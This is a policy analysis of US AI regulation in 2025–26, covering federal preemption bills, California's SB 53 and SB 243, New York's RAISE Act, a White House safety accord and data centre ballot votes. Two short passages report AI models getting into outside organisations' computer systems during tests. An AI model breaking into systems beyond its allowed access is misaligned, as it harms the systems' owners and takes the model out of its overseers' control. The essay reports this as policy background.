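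Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had anticipated this problem after the 2025 vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Kak said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. Unions, safety groups and religious conservatives had united against a ban that offered nothing in return, but a bill that offered federal audits made each group decide how much it valued them.

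Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

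Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes praise from nine policy, research or advocacy groups and no companies. The sponsors chose whom to quote, so this doesn't prove that companies opposed the bill, but they would probably have quoted OpenAI or Google if either had supported it.

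The new version was narrower but would last longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the preemption has no end date and would begin immediately, while a market for audits would take years to develop. A state could therefore lose the power to require outside checks long before the federal ones were ready.

### Connecticut and the idea of a federal minimum

States kept passing AI laws in the meantime. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a legislative hearing in March 2026 and on May 7 asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. CCIA warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed the bill, despite five months of threats from Washington. Colorado, however, weakened its own law in the same month.

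Trahan changed her position on November 19, after Democrats won control of the next House. A new summary of the FRONTIER Act proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. As of November 29, the sponsors hadn't released the full text.

Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state gave them three. Under the July version of the bill, 15 days could become the rule everywhere. With a federal minimum, developers would still have to meet the three-day deadline in that state. The minimum would help people in states with weak laws or none, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they have asked for. It could also lead to lawsuits over which laws count as "more protective", for example if a state required more detailed reports but allowed more time to file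 them.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Federal duties for developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years and later five | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | A similar ban | None | Left out of the final bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and loss of some funding | None | Signed, but can't repeal state laws |
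| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas, with no end date | Similar, plus emergency suspensions | Not passed |
| Proposed revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal ones | Full text not released | Being drafted |

### What did other businesses do?

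Businesses outside the AI sector mostly supported preemption in writing, but there is little evidence that they fought hard for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association asked for it in the autumn of 2025 in response to a White House request for comments, so they had to write little more than a few paragraphs.

The evidence of other industries' involvement in the moratorium dispute is mostly indirect. INCOMPAS also represents energy companies and law firms, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, and American Edge's advertisements featured manufacturers. Neither fact shows how much manufacturers or energy companies cared about the ban. Even if the Chamber's lobbyists pressed senators on it every day in June 2025, they did not have to disclose which side they took.

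The moratorium would have blocked laws like Colorado's, which put duties on deployers such as banks, hospitals and employers. Both House bills of 2026 would leave such laws in place and override only rules for developers. Deployers therefore lost the part of preemption that mattered most to them, which suggests their associations had little influence over the talks or didn't use what they had. But Trahan and the other Democratic sponsors might have refused to go further regardless of lobbying.

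The main opponents of preemption were public officials, unions and campaign groups. Most other companies either sided with the AI companies or were hard to find in the debate, so the conflict does not look like one between AI companies and the rest of business.

### Did the industry lose or get what it wanted?

There is a strong case that the industry lost. It failed twice to get Congress to override state AI laws, and each new version of the House bill would override less state law than the one before. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, by CCIA's count. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the safety of the most powerful models.

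The opposite reading is that the industry really wanted to avoid binding federal rules, and succeeded. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In 2025, OpenAI asked for preemption and a voluntary federal framework. It didn't get preemption, but the federal reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has accused companies of telling states to leave regulation to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act.

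This reading overstates lobbyists' influence. Congress often fails to pass laws even when lobbyists don't oppose them, and it still hasn't passed a general privacy law. Unions and consumer groups also opposed the June draft, despite its federal audits, because it limited state laws. Each side has found it easier to block the other's proposals than to pass its own, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that defenders of existing policy have the advantage.

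The lack of federal rules also helps AI companies much less while states can write their own. According to Obsolete, companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them, so a California law can affect how a developer works everywhere. The industry stopped Congress from passing binding rules but did not stop the states.

AI companies have had more success weakening state laws one at a time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a milder law, and Colorado dropped many of its law's requirements before they took effect. Losing on preemption therefore hurt the companies less than it would have if states had passed the strictest bills they considered.

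A federal minimum could leave the companies worse off, because it would add federal duties without exempting them from stricter state laws. Companies that have asked for a national standard since 2025 might then have reason to lobby against one. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless Congress could override a veto, and the White House has asked for something much closer to the industry's original request.

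## Which AI rules can win enough support to pass?

AI rules have passed most easily when they required little of the companies they cover. California and New York have adopted safety laws for the largest AI developers, and California has one for companion chatbots, but each lost its most demanding requirements during the legislative process. Rules may also pass more easily if they exempt deployers, apply to few companies or address a visible harm, though the evidence is mixed and comes from a handful of cases.

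The table compares the three laws with an agreement that six companies signed at the White House in 2026.

| Rule | Main duties | Main cuts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Outside audits; fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with faster incident reports | Outside audits; a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
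| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbot companies have a suicide protocol and extra safeguards for minors | Outside audits; limits on addictive rewards | Lawsuits by injured users |
| White House accord | Signatories set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Not known | None |

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most powerful models. Scott Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a report on each new model and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.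 They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It doesn't set a safety standard. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own plan, but a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's requirements. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

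Anthropic, California's labour federation, Common Sense Media and many AI safety groups supported the bill. All nine registered opponents were business associations, and four, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would drop their opposition if legislators made further changes. OpenAI and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents, though Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes both as giving the law soft support.

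Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other large developers already did. The California Chamber, in a joint letter with two technology associations, objected that small companies could build dangerous models too, and that developers could face $1 million fines for paperwork errors. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had already removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also took contractors out of the bill's whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a danger has less protection than an employee.

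### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill covered developers based on how much they spent on computing, so it could have applied to a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

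The campaign against the RAISE Act was expensive for a state bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on advertisements against this and other New York bills. Alphabet and Meta also focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Unions, some start-ups and investors, and 84% of New Yorkers in one poll supported the bill.

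In a joint letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, technology associations and free-market groups argued that audits would slow development and hurt start-ups. They also compared holding developers responsible for misuse to blaming a carmaker for every accident. Carmakers do have to meet safety standards and can be liable for defects, which weakens the comparison.

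Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53 (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)). Lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new oversight office. But the final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, does not require audits, ban unsafe releases or include a whistleblower section (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The state attorney general can fine developers, but individuals have no right to sue under the law (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

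Some of the opposition to New York's RAISE Act faded once it resembled California's law. In June the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would squander New York's position as a leader in AI. In December the group called the agreed version "a positive step". OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

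### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that can act as a friend or romantic partner over many conversations. In 2025, lawsuits and news reports linked chatbots to the deaths of several young people, and California's legislature passed two bills in response.

SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees (California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025)).

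The other bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several technology groups at first opposed both bills, then backed SB 243 as the alternative. By then, legislators had removed SB 243's requirement for outside audits, delayed some of its other duties and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to the California Legislature.

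Common Sense Media, the campaign group Tech Oversight and California's paediatricians then withdrew their support for SB 243. The paediatricians warned that a law this weak could mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote it. Newsom signed SB 243 in October and vetoed AB 1064.

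### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several developers had recently admitted that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should control dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

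Nobody can enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The companies thus promised outside audits, a requirement legislators had removed from all three state laws. The companies may mind audits less than the penalties for skipping one, or the hacking incidents may have changed their minds. SB 53 could make part of the promise enforceable, because it requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to follow their own plans. A company that wrote a yearly audit into its plan could be fined for missing it, though it could avoid this by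 keeping the description vague.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have been much tougher on data centres than legislators have been on AI models. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions pollution.

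Ballot measures against data centres are the clearest case of a diffuse interest beating AI companies. Few residents would gain enough from stopping a data centre to pay for a lobbying campaign. But once a measure was on the ballot, they only had to vote, and many were voting in the midterms anyway. They could also see the buildings and their own electricity bills.

The interest wasn't entirely diffuse, though. A household next to a proposed site may fear losing thousands of dollars in property value, and its neighbours are easy to find and organise. The measures also probably reached the ballot in places where opposition was already strong. All 41 votes were held in the same national mood, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 41 independent ones.

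A company that loses a local vote can look for another town, which makes state policy more important. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for construction to stop until the legislature could pass restrictions. Opponents of data centres will find state measures harder to win than a town vote, because they need a majority of legislators, and utilities and building unions have influence throughout the state. Neither stopping construction nor ending the exemption would affect how AI developers test their models.

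### Which features helped?

If rules pass more easily when they spare deployers, bind few companies or address a visible harm, proposals with more of these features should do better. The table adds two vetoed bills and Colorado's two AI laws to the comparison. It leaves out the White House accord because no legislature had to pass it.

| Proposal | Spares most deployers | Binds few companies | Visible harm | Result |
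|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre measures, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all went against the industry |
| SB 243, 2025 | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Passed after cuts |
| AB 1064, 2025 | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Passed after cuts |
| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | No | Passed after cuts |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Vetoed |
| Colorado's first law, 2024 | No | No | No | Passed, then replaced |
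| Colorado's second law, 2026 | No | No | No | Passed |

The three features don't separate the bills that became law from those that failed. The same governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, though both bound only the largest developers. AB 1064 and SB 243 responded to the same deaths in the same year, but only SB 243 became law. Colorado's second law binds deployers in many industries and still passed almost unanimously.

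The results fit better with what each proposal required, since the weaker ones passed. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent disasters, while SB 53 mainly makes them publish what they do. AB 1064 could have kept some products away from children altogether, while SB 243 requires warnings and a protocol. Colorado's second law dropped the general duty of care in its first. But the failed bills may have helped the weaker ones pass. Technology groups had much less reason to accept SB 243 before AB 1064 looked likely to reach the governor.

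Sparing deployers seems to reduce the number of opponents. Twenty-two banks, lenders, insurers and hospitals or their associations registered positions on Colorado's first law, but none appears on the list for SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 53, so sparing deployers doesn't guarantee that broad business groups won't oppose a bill. It can also be unclear whether a bill spares deployers. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warns that SB 243 might apply to a hotel whose virtual concierge chats with guests.

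Governors were a bigger obstacle than legislatures. California's legislature passed both bills that Newsom vetoed, and New York's passed the RAISE Act before Hochul demanded a rewrite. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office was also consulted on the late changes to SB 243. Once a bill reaches the governor, companies trying to stop or weaken it have to persuade one person, and most of the bargaining happens in private.

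Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since three governors decided seven of them. They are also the cases that attracted attention. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York passed safety rules for AI companions in its 2025 budget with much less publicity than SB 243. In a proper test, researchers would rate what each bill in a random sample required, and of whom, without knowing which had passed.

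### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The political scientist Amanda Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that this explains why some firms backed climate regulation.

Suppose coal and gas plants sell electricity in the same market, and coal plants set the price. Coal plants release about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and gas plants about 0.4 tonnes. A charge of $20 a tonne raises costs by $20 per megawatt-hour for coal plants and $8 for gas plants. If the market price rises by the full $20, the gas plant's owner earns $12 more on every megawatt-hour after paying the charge.

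Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly fits this pattern. Anthropic argued in its letter that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". But the law probably gave Anthropic little advantage over rivals, because Google, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar programmes and smaller developers are exempt from most of its duties.

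The comparison with climate policy works less well for deployers. Two hospitals that use the same AI tool would face similar costs under a new law, so neither could expect the law to help it take patients from the other. A bank that competes with lightly regulated online lenders might gain from a law that covered both, but most businesses that have stayed out of the debate don't have lightly regulated rivals.

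There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A carbon charge applies directly to the harmful emissions, so it reduces them even if its supporters only want to hurt coal companies. Without such a measure for AI, a developer could push for a test that its own models pass easily and its rivals' don't, whether or not the test makes anyone safer.

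### How could stricter rules win more support?

One way to win support for an AI rule is to require developers to provide something deployers would pay for. A hospital that buys software to read scans wants to know how often the software is wrong, for which patients, and whether an update has changed either. If the law required developers to provide this information, thousands of hospitals would no longer have to negotiate for it separately. Hospitals have already backed some duties on their suppliers, in Colorado and in their requests to the White House.

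Broad business associations would be harder to win over, because they represent developers too. In its letter on SB 53, the California Chamber asked for the law to state that a developer's duties end when another company substantially modifies its model. That would protect the developer and could leave the other company responsible for flaws it didn't create. Supporters of developer duties would probably do better with single-industry associations, such as those for hospitals.

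Liability and insurance could create a group that loses money when AI is unsafe. Suppose a developer must insure against the first $1 billion of damage from its models, and the insurer puts the chance of a full loss at 1% a year. The insurer then expects to pay $10 million a year. A security measure that halves the risk saves the insurer $5 million a year, which gives it a reason to insist on the measure or lobby for a law requiring it. Car insurers did something similar after the Reagan administration cancelled a rule in 1981 that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't justified the decision.

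Insurers would be less useful against the worst risks. A policy capped at $1 billion gives an insurer no reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion, and insurers have little past data for setting premiums. Insurers also use AI themselves and have lobbied on rules that would bind them. Legislators would have to pass the liability law before it had created its own supporters, and liability was the main reason Meta gave for opposing SB 1047.

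SB 243 shows that a bill creating some liability can pass. Its minimum damages of $1,000 and coverage of legal fees give lawyers a reason to take cases that would otherwise be too small, and those lawyers may later lobby to keep the law. The American Innovators Network urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would invite "speculative lawsuits".

A standing agency could keep working on AI after the public lost interest. Callander favours creating one early, and suggests that finance might look different today if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. If it isn't clear which agency regulates AI, companies can also seek out the friendliest one. New York's new office has some of the features a standing agency would need. Fees from large developers help to pay for it, and it can add reporting requirements without a new law. In California, by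 contrast, yearly recommendations to the legislature replaced the attorney general's power to change which developers SB 53 covers.

An agency can still lose its independence if its staff hope to work for the companies they regulate, or if a new administration opposes its mission. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's acting director told its employees to stop most of their work.

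Better disclosure would cost much less. New rules could require federal lobbyists to name the bill, their position and the changes they want, and trade associations to name the members that asked for a position. A hospital might then discover that an association it pays is arguing for its suppliers. Requiring lobbyists only to state their position wouldn't be enough, since most positions in Colorado's lobbying records are neutral. The rules should also cover letters to governors, because governors forced or encouraged many of the largest cuts. The American Innovators Network's letter on SB 243 became public only because a journalist obtained it.

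### Would rules with business support protect the public?

The main objection to this is that companies will support rules that help them and remove whatever protects everyone else. A hospital wants accurate software because mistakes hurt its patients and its finances. But a bank may accept a scoring tool that wrongly turns down some good applicants, as long as the loans it does make are profitable. Hardly any deployer would pay to prevent a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because it would bear only a tiny share of the damage.

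The reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act show how much a bill can lose before it passes. Under both laws, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Developers probably wouldn't have to report similar cases under either law if nobody was hurt, even though this kind of behaviour led to the White House accord.

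Supporters of modest laws reply that legislators can strengthen these laws later. From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents developers report, which could give legislators evidence for stricter rules. A later bill would extend SB 243's protections for minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that its final version proved SB 53 was not "the ceiling on AI safety".

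New York's experience also supports the objection. Hochul could propose replacing the RAISE Act with SB 53 only because California had already weakened that bill. The sponsors had to give up audits and the ban on unsafe releases to get a law slightly stricter than SB 53.
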